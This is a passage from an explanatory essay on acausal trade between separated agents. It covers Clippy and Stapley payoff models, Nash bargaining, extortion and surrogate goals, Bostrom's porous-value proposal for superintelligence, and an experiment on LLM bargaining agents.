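Armstrong called this the *double decrease*. If q halves, the partner is half as likely to exist, and it gives half as much because it has the same doubts, so the expected gain falls to a quarter. Cutting back is still the right response, because agents who kept giving 1 unit each would gain nothing on average at q = 0.5 and lose 0.4 at q = 0.1.

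Doubt about the link between the agents' choices has the same effect as doubt about whether the partner exists. If q and the link strength are both 0.5, each agent should act as if q were 0.25, which leaves an expected gain of about 0.03.

One agent's doubts can also hurt a partner who has none. Suppose the first agent is sure that the second exists, but the second thinks there is only a 10% chance that the first does. If they exchange equal amounts of help, the second agent will give no more than 0.1, so the first gains 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095 instead of 0.5.

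The double decrease depends on each additional unit of help requiring a larger sacrifice than the last. But Clippy always gives up 1 paperclip to make 10 staples, however much time it has already spent on staples. If Stapley exists with probability q and would certainly return the favour, Clippy gains an expected 10q − 1 paperclips for each paperclip it gives up. It should therefore help as much as it can when q is above 0.1 and not at all when q is below 0.1.

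Having fewer partners affects an agent's gain differently from being unsure whether those partners exist. In the comments under his post, Armstrong considered three agents who all certainly exist and each help the other two. Each agent gives up 1/2 for each partner it helps and receives 1 from each partner, for a net gain of 1. With n partners, each agent gains n/2, so losing half of them only halves the gain.

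The gain grows faster than this if an agent loses less by helping several partners together than by helping them separately. In the extreme case, a single act helps every partner, and the agent loses no more than it would by helping one. An agent with n partners should then give n units to each. It loses n²/2 and receives n², for a net gain of n²/2, which is 2 with two partners and 4.5 with three.

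An agent can expect to gain much less from several partners who might exist than from one who certainly does. Suppose ten possible partners each have a 10% chance of existing, so that on average one of them does. If the agent has to help them separately, it expects to gain only 0.005 from each, or 0.05 in total. It would need a hundred such partners to match the 0.5 that it could gain from a single certain one.

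### What everybody else produces

Treutlein models a world with n players, each of whom has a type. A player's type consists of its values and its circumstances. The expected utility of a player of type t is

α(t,t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × α(t′,t).

Here α(t,t) is the utility that the player produces for itself. The sum runs over every type t′, including the player's own. A player of type t assigns probability p(t′|t) to any given other player having type t′, and α(t′,t) is the utility that one player of type t′ produces for a player of type t. The first term is u and the second is v.

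Suppose Clippy is one of 1,001 players, thinks each of the others is equally likely to be a Clippy or a Stapley, and cares about paperclips wherever they are. If every player makes one of its favourite item, Clippy expects 1 + 1,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 501 paperclips. If every player makes 10 of the other item, it expects 0 + 1,000 × 0.5 × 10 = 5,000. Clippy's own factory contributes only one paperclip to the first total and none to the second.

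When n is large, Treutlein therefore leaves out the first term. The equivalence results suggested that an agent could instead keep u and drop v, and this is still true for an agent that uses causal expectations. But if Clippy's choice is strong evidence about what the other players choose, Clippy can drop u and almost always make the same decisions.

Clippy does have to consider the other Clippies, who also stop making paperclips if they cooperate. If s is the probability that any given other player is a Stapley, then with many players Clippy expects about 10s paperclips per player if everyone cooperates and 1 − s if nobody does. Cooperation is better if s is above 1/11, or about 9%. If Clippy is certain that all the others are Clippies too, it has nobody to trade with.

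An agent's own existence may lead it to expect many others of its type. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a tenth of all agents are paperclip makers, and otherwise only one in a billion is. If Clippy thinks of itself as a random draw from all agents, finding that it is a paperclip maker should make it almost certain that a tenth of them are. Stapley doesn't know about Clippy, so it can't make this inference and expects only about one agent in a thousand to be a paperclip maker. *Acausal trade* points out that the only agents who know that Clippy's type is common here are others of the same type. Clippy has the least reason to trade with those agents.

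### Square roots and logarithms

How quickly the gains shrink also depends on how much utility extra resources add. Treutlein compares two cases in which many players of two types have equal resources, and each player divides them between the two types' values. In the first case, utility is the square root of the resources spent on a type's values, so four times the resources produce twice the utility. Armstrong's model, in which each extra unit of help takes more resources than the last, has this form. In the second case, utility is the logarithm of the resources, so every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility.

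The table gives the results of Treutlein's formulas, with gains shown as percentages of what a player would expect without trade. The logarithmic case assumes that each player has a billion units of resources. In the square-root case, the amount does not affect the percentages.

| Probability that another player is of the other type | Square root: share given away | Square root: gain | Logarithm: share given away | Logarithm: gain |
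|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 0.7% |

The square-root columns show the double decrease. In the logarithmic case, players give away a share equal to their belief in the other type, and the gain falls much more slowly because even a small share of a large fortune produces a lot of utility. A tenth of a billion units produces 89% as much utility as the whole billion would, and giving it up reduces the utility the giver could produce for itself by only about 0.5%. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which everyone has far more to gain from trading at all than from getting a larger share of the gains.

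This depends on the players being rich. If each has 100 units instead of a billion, the gain at a belief of 10% is only about 3%. At a belief of 1% there is no trade, because a hundredth of 100 units is one unit, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

### Values that strangers can serve

A stranger can increase some unchangeable terms much more easily than others. Armstrong's ideal trade is between an agent who likes staples and an agent who likes green things. Both can make green staples, and each gives up almost nothing by doing so. A third agent who likes blue things could make a similar deal with the agent who likes staples, but not with the one who likes green things.

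*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes two agents who have nothing to trade. A queen in one universe wants only paperclips, and a king in another wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one of them uses for the other's item can't go towards their own, so they can't both gain. If they also get more efficient with practice, each does best to specialise in their own item. By contrast, Clippy and Stapley can trade, but only because each is ten times better at making what the other wants.

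The value of a partner's help also depends on whether an agent cares about totals or averages. Suppose there are 100 people with a well-being of 8 each, and a distant partner creates another 100 with a well-being of 6. Total well-being rises from 800 to 1,400, but the average falls from 8 to 7, so an agent that values the average would have preferred the partner to do nothing. Armstrong thought that utilities based on averages were almost impossible to trade with. Treutlein's formula excludes them, because it applies only when each player's contribution has the same value whatever the others do.

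Agents who value each additional object less than the last fall in between. An agent that values the number of distinct flourishing humans gains little from a partner who creates the same people as everyone else. Such agents also need to know how many partners there are. If an agent's utility is the number of objects, a one in a thousand chance of 1,000 partners who each make one object is as good as one such partner for certain. If its utility is the square root of that number, the certain partner is worth 1 and the gamble is worth only √1,000/1,000, or about 0.03.

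Some agents have values that a distant partner can't promote. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants a large network in which every node knows the name of every other node. A distant partner could easily build such a network, but its nodes wouldn't know the names in the first one. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who can't exist under our laws of physics. He also imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value each new theorem only the first time anyone proves it. Outsiders don't know what these mathematicians have already proved, and would be unlikely to find anything they had missed.

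A partner also has to work out what to make, so values that are simple or widely held are easier to help with. Some values directly conflict, as when one agent wants more green in the universe and another wants less. Either agent can offer at most to hold back from pursuing its own goal, and the conflict also makes threats possible.

Two agents don't have to be able to help each other directly. Clippy might be able to help Stapley, who can help only a third agent, who can help only Clippy. If all three decide alike, each gains by being generous. Oesterheld generalises this to n agents who all make the same choice. Each can produce b units of utility for itself, or B units for each of m agents picked at random. If they are all generous, each is picked n × m/n = m times on average, so generosity is better when

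m × B > b.

The number of agents cancels out, and so does the number of selfish agents whose choices have nothing to do with theirs.

### A value designed for trade

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) suggests giving an artificial agent a value that strangers can serve using very few resources. He worries that people might build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, before they know how to give it good values. As a fallback, they could make it want to please superintelligences elsewhere, some of which might care about humans or about any civilisation that builds an AI.

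Bostrom calls a value *porous* if, like a sponge, it takes up a lot of space but leaves room for other things. For instance, an AI might want every Hubble volume (a region roughly the size of the universe we can observe) to contain at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI could make a cookie only in its own region, but a superintelligence in any other region could make one there with almost no resources. The AI would therefore have a reason to do what those superintelligences wanted in return.

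Leaving out a tiny extra term, Bostrom's utility function is

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂),

where U₁ is the AI's main goal (and is positive), U₂ is the fraction of other AIs that make a cookie, and γ is the weight on cookies. If the AI's choices had no link with U₂, it could ignore the cookies, just as someone of fixed height could ignore height when their utility was wealth multiplied by height.

Suppose γ is 0.1, and the AI turned out to want only paperclips and controls 100 billion galaxies. Nobody is making cookies yet. If 1% of the other AIs started to make them, U would rise by 0.1%, so the AI would give up as much as 0.1% of its galaxies, or about 100 million, for this. (Bostrom says a billion, but that is ten times what his formula implies.) Even if the other AIs capture only 1% of those galaxies, only 1% of those AIs have any human-friendly values, and those values have only 1% of the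 influence over what they do, humans would still get 100 galaxies.

The cookie must be easy for people to specify and for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for a civilisation like ours to discover. Otherwise the AI might reward partners who have little to offer. The guess need not be exact, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different files with few resources.

How the AI counts cookies also matters. If only one Hubble volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, all of them together could hardly change the fraction of volumes that have a cookie, so U₂ uses a fraction of AIs instead. But counting AIs would encourage an AI to copy itself to gain more influence, so Bostrom would count only AIs that arose independently. He would also count only the nearest ones, because if too many AIs shared the influence, each share might be too small to justify making a cookie.

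Another difficulty is that if many AIs want cookies, the right kind could turn up whether or not our AI traded for it, which would leave our AI no reason to trade. Bostrom proposes an "exclusivity clause", under which a cookie counts only if its maker built it to trade with our AI. In one version, there must be one more cookie of this kind than there would have been if our AI had wanted a different kind. The clause would stop U₂ from counting cookies that would exist anyway, but somebody would have to define that comparison precisely enough to program it.

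### Partners who know nothing about each other

Two agents engaged in acausal trade have no source of detailed information about each other, although stories about such trade usually have them model each other in detail. *Acausal trade* says that "the other agents truly know nothing about you". At best, they can estimate how often life evolves and what it tends to want, perhaps with the help of simulations.

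An unusual agent therefore has little to gain from trade and little reason to take part. Armstrong imagined a community of humans who share one utility function and choose someone to decide how to use all their resources. By coincidence, this person's way of making decisions has no link to that of the others. Distant agents can't know who was chosen, so the person can refuse to trade without affecting how those agents treat humanity. Armstrong thought there might be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and wants something different enough.

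Other critics say that there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, so even a superintelligence couldn't work out what each would do. They also compare acausal trade to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. The usual reply to Pascal is that other possible gods might reward other beliefs. Similarly, for every agent that would reward Clippy for making staples, there may be another that would reward it for not making them. If the two are equally likely and offer equal rewards, Clippy should ignore both. To justify a trade, Clippy needs a reason to think that one kind is more common or has more to offer.

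Oesterheld replies partly by appealing to large numbers. He supposes that 99.99% of agents have no link with us, but that the rest still number a billion. If each of those is 1% more likely to cooperate if we do, then our cooperation is evidence that 10 million more of them cooperate.

With a single Stapley and a link strength of 0.01, Clippy expects to gain 0.1 paperclips by cooperating but gives up 1, so it should defect. Now suppose there are a billion linked agents, half of them Clippies and half Stapleys. If Clippy cooperates, it should expect 5 million more Clippies to cooperate, which loses 5 million paperclips, and 5 million more Stapleys, which adds 50 million. The net gain is 45 million paperclips, so the one that Clippy itself gives up is negligible.

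But large numbers help only if many agents share the same values. Suppose instead that the billion agents all want different things, and that each cooperator makes 10 of whatever a randomly chosen agent wants. The 10 million extra cooperators then bring Clippy only 0.1 paperclips on average, the same as a single Stapley did. Treutlein similarly warns that an agent may not be able to ignore what it produces for itself if there are as many types as players.

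How much an unseen partner can help depends a lot on how values are distributed. Oesterheld pictures them on a map. If they form tiny clusters with empty space between them, a helper who aims slightly wrong will produce something nobody wants. If they fill one compact region, a near miss still helps somebody. He thinks the second case may well be closer to the truth, because a large enough universe would contain many variations on any religion or culture. A helper doesn't need to know which species it is helping, as long as it helps enough agents whose choices are linked with its own.

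Bostrom explains why it would be hard to aim at a particular species. He considers defining the cookie as the human genome, so that only AIs built by creatures very like us could guess it. A small universe would probably contain no such AIs, and a universe large enough to contain them would also contain AIs that wanted almost every other genome. A superintelligence could then make any genome at random and expect to please some AI, so our AI would not attract partners like us in particular.

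Oesterheld suggests learning what distant agents value by studying people and by studying the processes that shape values, such as biological and cultural evolution. Few aliens will care about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about the welfare of others who might return a favour. Narrow loyalties also tend to have opponents, so serving them may offend as many agents as it pleases. He therefore expects trade to favour widely shared concerns such as welfare, justice and freedom.

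Oesterheld also cites a study in which Paul Bain and colleagues asked people how various changes, such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change, would affect society in 2050. Only the expectation that a change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted support for it. Oesterheld thinks people might care about distant civilisations in a similar way, but he treats this as an illustration. The study didn't ask about aliens, and people may have valued kindness mainly because it makes others better off.

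The evidence from humans may also be unrepresentative because, as Oesterheld acknowledges, most of our potential partners could be AIs or computer emulations of brains. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on evidential cooperation lists a later paper on whether people can benefit the values of distant AIs, though the centre says that this area is not currently one of its research priorities. Oesterheld advises doing things that would be useful whatever the others value. For example, people could make sure that future AIs, which may understand distant agents much better, reason well about this kind of cooperation.

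Many people have told Oesterheld that, with so much uncertainty, we should just serve our own values. He answers that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth want many different things, and nobody has much reason to think their own values are the most common elsewhere. This is a good reply for someone who has met people with other values, but it is less convincing for an agent like Clippy if the only mind it has observed is its own. Clippy's existence is some evidence that there are other paperclip makers, but Clippy would have to infer from theory alone that there are any staple makers.

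## On what terms separated agents would trade

Clippy and Stapley had only one deal to consider, since each could either help the other or not. Most agents could make many different deals, and agents who can't communicate have to choose the same one independently.

### The problem of scale

A single agent makes the same decisions whether its utility function is u or 10u. But the scale of each utility function matters in a deal that adds the agents' utilities together, so Armstrong's model of trade fixes one scale for each agent.

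The following example is new. Suppose Clippy and Stapley each have a factory and one ton of steel to divide between paperclips and staples. Each factory adds to Clippy's utility the square root of the tons it spends on paperclips, and to Stapley's utility the square root of the tons it spends on staples. If Clippy makes only paperclips and Stapley makes only staples, each gets a utility of √1 + √0 = 1. If they both split their steel equally, each gets √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41.

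The equal split maximises u₁ + u₂. Suppose Stapley's designer had instead written its utility function as 10u₂. Stapley would behave no differently on its own. But to maximise u₁ + 10u₂, both factories must spend 100/101 of their steel on staples. Clippy then gets 2 × √(1/101), or about 0.20, compared with the 1 it would get without a deal. Stapley gets about 1.99, measured in u₂.

Armstrong's standard of fairness, equal gains for both sides, also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction. If Stapley's gains are multiplied by ten, the two sides gain equally when Clippy gets 1.69 and Stapley gets 1.07 in the old units. An agent that could choose its own scale would want large numbers under the first rule and small ones under Armstrong's.

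### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids this problem. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, the outcome without a deal. Clippy and Stapley each get 1 without a deal, so the solution maximises (u₁ − 1)(u₂ − 1). For the equal split, this product is 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17. If both factories spent 60% of their steel on paperclips, the product would be 0.55 × 0.26, or about 0.15.

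Replacing u₂ with 10u₂ changes the product to

(u₁ − 1)(10u₂ − 10) = 10(u₁ − 1)(u₂ − 1).

This makes every product ten times as large, so the equal split is still the best. Adding a constant to either utility function has no effect, because the constant is also part of the disagreement point and cancels out. Any term that neither party's choices affect, such as how life is going on a planet that neither can reach, cancels out for the same reason.

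Treutlein thinks Nash's rule could be useful even to agents who never bargain, because it might be a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The rule is the only one that meets a short list of plausible conditions: no agent could do better without another doing worse, rescaling an agent's utility function doesn't change the outcome, agents in symmetric positions are treated alike, and removing an option that nobody would have chosen makes no difference. An agent elsewhere who looked for a rule with these properties would find the same one. Treutlein admits that this is a guess about psychology, since it assumes that if we look for such a rule, the others will too.

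Another well-known rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Treutlein objects that this rule can ignore how many agents hold each set of values. Suppose three agents can divide one extra unit of utility, and two of them have the same values. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared values and half to the third agent. Nash's rule maximises x × x × (1 − x), where x is the part that goes to the shared values, and so gives them two thirds.

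Treutlein also found over ten times as many papers on Nash's rule as on its rival, though this may be partly because Nash was first and is more famous. Either way, the count is weak evidence about what agents elsewhere would choose.

### Common weights

When the benefits from different places add up, agents can reach a Pareto optimal outcome by all maximising the same weighted sum of utilities. Treutlein proved that if the agents can also vary their choices smoothly, they can't reach such an outcome by using different weights from one another.

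If Clippy maximises 2u₁ + u₂ and Stapley maximises u₁ + 2u₂, each spends 80% of its steel on its own item and gets √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.34, which is better than no deal but worse than the 1.41 from an equal split. If Clippy moved a little more steel from paperclips to staples, u₂ would rise by twice as much as u₁ fell. Stapley could do the reverse, and both would then be better off. In a fully efficient compromise, an agent gives its own values no more weight than a distant trading partner gives them.

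The theorem doesn't determine what the common weights should be. Oesterheld suggested rescaling the utility functions so that they all have the same variance across possible outcomes, and adding them. This solves the problem in the steel example because it undoes the multiplication by ten.

But Treutlein describes a case in which agent A would be better off without the compromise. A can give up 1 unit of utility to give agent B 3 units. B's only alternative action would lower B's utility by 1 unit and A's by 3, so B has nothing to offer. The two utility functions already have the same variance, so their sum is highest if A makes the sacrifice and gets nothing back. Nash's rule never requires such a sacrifice, because it allows only outcomes in which everyone does at least as well as at the disagreement point.

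### What would happen without a deal

In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point is what happens if somebody walks out. Agents who never negotiate can't walk out, so it isn't clear what their disagreement point should be.

A natural candidate is the Nash equilibrium in which all the agents pursue only their own values, as they would if their choices weren't linked. Another is the *threat point*, which Nash proposed in 1953. There, each agent chooses its fallback to get itself a better deal, knowing that everyone will then follow Nash's rule. Treutlein compares them in a prisoner's dilemma where B has the extra option of hurting A (A's payoff comes first):

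| | B cooperates | B defects | B hurts A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| A defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If the disagreement point is mutual defection, Nash's rule gives each player 4. Suppose the disagreement point is instead the threat point, where B hurts A, leaving A with −3 and B with 2. Nash's rule then gives A an average of 2.5 and B an average of 4.75. A gets less than the 3 it would get if neither cooperated, even though B never carries out the threat.

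Treutlein proved that the deal based on the threat point is also a dependency equilibrium, so the players could have consistent beliefs that support it. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter to agents who don't bargain, but leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

### When some agents would rather leave

A compromise among everyone may also fail because a smaller group can do better by itself. Suppose A, B and C each get 3 by working for themselves. A and B can each instead produce either 2.5 for A and 2.5 for B, or 2 for each of the three agents. C can produce at most 0.5 each for A and B.

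If the disagreement point is each agent working only for itself, Nash's rule gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67. C gains the most while continuing to work only for itself. If A and B ignored C and cooperated with each other, they would get 5 each. Separated agents could form such a group without announcing it, since A only has to decide to help B but not C and take this decision as evidence that B will do the same.

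Treutlein proved that when benefits add up and outsiders don't make threats, there is always some outcome that no group would want to leave. However, that outcome may be worse for somebody than no cooperation. In one example, without cooperation, A and B each produce 5 for themselves and, as a side effect, 5 for C. C also produces 5 for itself, so it gets 15. If A and B instead pursue a goal they share, they get 8 each and C gets only 5. A deal that gave A and B 6 each and C 17 would be better for everyone than no cooperation, but A and B would leave it to get 8 each.

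Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. One alternative Treutlein suggests is the highest payoff an agent could get if the others, without making threats, chose the compromises that were worst for it. In this example, that is 5 for each agent, and Nash's rule then gives them 7, 7 and 11. But A and B would still do better by leaving, so this alternative doesn't guarantee a stable deal.

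### Agents who might not exist

The weights may also depend on when the agents imagine making the deal. Armstrong compared several possibilities in the part of *Acausal trade* on decision algorithms. Let p₁ be the probability that Clippy exists, p₂ that Stapley exists, and p₁₂ that both do.

Armstrong first imagined "waiting souls", who represent each utility function and bargain before anybody exists. If they gave every function equal weight, a function whose owner had a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would count as much as any other, but it would count for nothing if that chance fell to zero. He therefore thought they should weight each function by its owner's probability of existing and agree to maximise p₁u₁ + p₂u₂. Under this arrangement, which has no double decrease, Clippy would help Stapley until gaining another unit of u₂ meant losing p₂/p₁ units of u₁.

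Under "existing souls", a utility function counts only if its owner exists. Clippy knows that it exists and thinks Stapley exists with probability p₁₂/p₁, so it helps Stapley until adding another unit of u₂ means giving up p₁₂/p₁ units of u₁. If the two can't both exist, p₁₂ is zero and neither helps the other. This fits Armstrong's argument in *Acausal trade* that it is always too late to insure against never existing.

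The existing souls could also weight each function by the probability that its owner exists. Clippy would then stop when another unit of u₂ required giving up p₂ × p₁₂/p₁² units of u₁. This weighting favours agents who are more likely to exist.

Suppose Clippy exists with probability 0.8 and Stapley with probability 0.5, independently of each other, and giving an amount g of help costs g²/2. The table shows what each would give, and what each would expect to gain once it knew that it existed:

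| Weighting | Clippy gives | Stapley gives | Clippy's gain | Stapley's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting souls | 0.63 | 1.60 | 0.60 | −0.78 |
| Existing souls | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Existing souls, weighted by probability | 0.31 | 1.28 | 0.59 | −0.57 |

Armstrong also considered agents who join only if they expect to gain. Under that condition, Stapley would reject two of these three arrangements. When such agents drop out, the others have fewer partners and less reason to give, which makes the double decrease worse. Armstrong expected disagreements about fairness to shrink the trading network further.

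### Extortion

An agent that gives weight to v can lose from doing so as well as gain. If others can only raise v, the worst they can do is withhold their help. For instance, Stapley can't make fewer than zero paperclips. But suppose Clippy also hates bent paperclips, each of which lowers its utility by 1, and Stapley can make 10 of them instead of its one staple. Stapley adopts a policy of doing so unless Clippy makes staples for it:

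| | Clippy's utility | Number of staples |
|---|---|---|
| Each works for itself | 1 | 1 |
| Each works for the other | 10 | 10 |
| Clippy gives in to the threat | 0 | 11 |
| Clippy refuses and Stapley carries out the threat | −9 | 0 |

If Clippy will reliably give in, Stapley gains more from extortion than from honest trade. A causal decision theorist in Clippy's place would ignore the threat, because nothing it did could affect how many bent paperclips Stapley made. If Stapley foresaw this, it would have no reason to make the threat.

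*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, while successful bargaining doesn't encourage anyone to harm you. Agents who never meet don't have reputations, but others' predictions of their policies have a similar effect. Always refusing works well against extortionists who predict that policy correctly, but badly against one who predicts wrongly or who committed to the threat without considering how Clippy would respond.

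The advantage of committing first could also lead to a race. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who is known to be unable to swerve will win against one who can, but if both drivers make themselves unable to swerve, they crash.

One proposed solution is to give in sometimes, but not often enough to make threats worthwhile. Suppose one person offers another a share of $10, and both get nothing if the second person refuses. If $5 is the fair share, someone who is offered $4 can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer, who keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, then gets slightly less on average than the $5 they would get from a fair split. Someone who follows this policy still usually reaches a deal with people who honestly disagree about what is fair. Committing first doesn't help the proposer, because the response depends only on the offer.

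Clippy could similarly give in with a probability just below 10/11, so that Stapley would expect fewer than 10 staples from extortion. But this assumes Stapley would otherwise get 10 from honest trade. If it would otherwise get only 1, Clippy must keep that probability below 1/11. Clippy therefore needs to know Stapley's payoffs and have some idea of what a fair deal would be. If Clippy doesn't know the payoffs, supporters of the method advise it to refuse.

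### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor criticises the CoCo value, a bargaining rule for players who can pay each other. In the two-player case, each player chooses a fallback action, then they do whatever makes the most money in total and split the gain over the fallback equally. Under this rule, a player who invents a costless way to do $1,000 of damage to the other can demand $500 for not using it.

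Diffractor suggests requiring each player's fallback to be a best response to the other's, so that nobody chooses one just because it hurts the other player. A commenter objected that an agent who chooses a whole policy in advance might carry out a harmful fallback. They suggested using whatever actually happens when bargaining fails, but noted that nobody observes this when bargaining succeeds; separated agents would never observe it. Diffractor's suggestion also has the problem that Treutlein found with equilibrium disagreement points, since A and B would leave any deal that protected C's 15.

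Treutlein mentions a later proposal by Diffractor, the ROSE value, as possibly relevant to separated agents. In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob has three options:

| Bob's action | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| His favourite | $40 | $10 |
| The best for their total | $30 | $50 |
| A spiteful one | $35 | −$65 |

Under the CoCo value, Bob's fallback is the spiteful action. The best total is $110 higher than the fallback total, so each gains $55, leaving Bob with $90 and Alice with −$10. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob $10, just enough to compensate him for not taking his favourite action. They end up with $40 each, and Bob gains nothing from having a spiteful option.

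One drawback of the ROSE value is that Bob gets none of the benefit of cooperating, so a baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away could charge only a cent for it. The rule may also still reward conditional threats, because a threat to harm someone unless they comply is hard to distinguish from an offer to reward them if they do.

### Making threats less harmful

Agents might also try to limit the damage when somebody carries out a threat. A *surrogate goal* makes an agent care about something harmless as much as it cares about what others might threaten. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100. She can then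 threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

The researchers tested ways of giving language models this goal in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate one that would cost the threatener the same amount. They wanted the model to respond to both in the same way. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked about as well as a method with three separate prompts, in which the model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. Both worked much better than a single prompt explaining the goal. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects, such as concern about burning money when nobody had made a threat. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an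 old model, so the comparison might differ with current models.

Clippy's designer could make Clippy mind Stapley's factory standing idle as much as it minds 10 bent paperclips. Stapley would lose one staple by idling its factory or by bending the paperclips, so it could threaten to idle the factory instead. This surrogate goal would add another unchangeable term to Clippy's utility function. If Clippy were a causal decision theorist, the term would make no difference to its choices. Otherwise, the term could affect what Stapley threatens, but only if Stapley knows about it. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the other side has to believe the goal is real, and Clippy can't send Stapley any evidence.

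Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to a game that leave everyone at least as well off however they would have played it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with chicken. One player has an extra option that they would never choose on their own, but that makes better outcomes possible if the players can pay each other. Before playing, both commit to a substitute game, in which every payoff x becomes 0.5x + 2.5:

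| Outcome | Original payoffs | Substitute payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One goes straight and the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a positive affine transformation, so the players have the same reasons as before to go straight or swerve and should play the same way. Every outcome is better than before for at least one player and worse for none. The players don't have to agree on who would have swerved, so they avoid the problem of choosing a disagreement point. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such improvements much more common in randomly generated games.

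Separated agents can't pay each other. They also can't use the commitments that Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, such as promises not to take certain actions, because players check those commitments by observing the game. Clippy and Stapley would have to predict each other's commitments, as they do each other's choices.

### Acausal normalcy

An agent could ask which norms nearly every agent would accept, instead of looking for deals with particular strangers. Supporters of this idea, known as "acausal normalcy", argue that if an agent does something many others value, many of them could reward it at once. Agents could work out the norms by reasoning, without simulating each other, much as two FairBots cooperate by finding proofs. On this view, moral philosophers already do something similar when they ask what beings like themselves should agree to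 do.

One candidate is a norm of getting consent before crossing boundaries, such as a person's skin, the walls of a home or a country's borders. Supporters suggest that civilisations should likewise get consent before filling each other's regions with copies of themselves. They also doubt that widely accepted norms would forbid a species from surviving, because most existing species want to survive.

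This approach requires less detailed knowledge of strangers than a one-to-one trade, but its supporters haven't shown that most agents would agree about boundaries. They acknowledge that humans often break such norms, and they don't expect AI systems to discover and follow them automatically. A very powerful agent may also gain little from weaker agents' cooperation, so the norms that emerge might favour the powerful.

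Norms of this kind also leave most of the bargaining problem unsolved. A norm against harming others would rule out making bent paperclips, but it wouldn't determine how much steel Stapley should use for straight ones.
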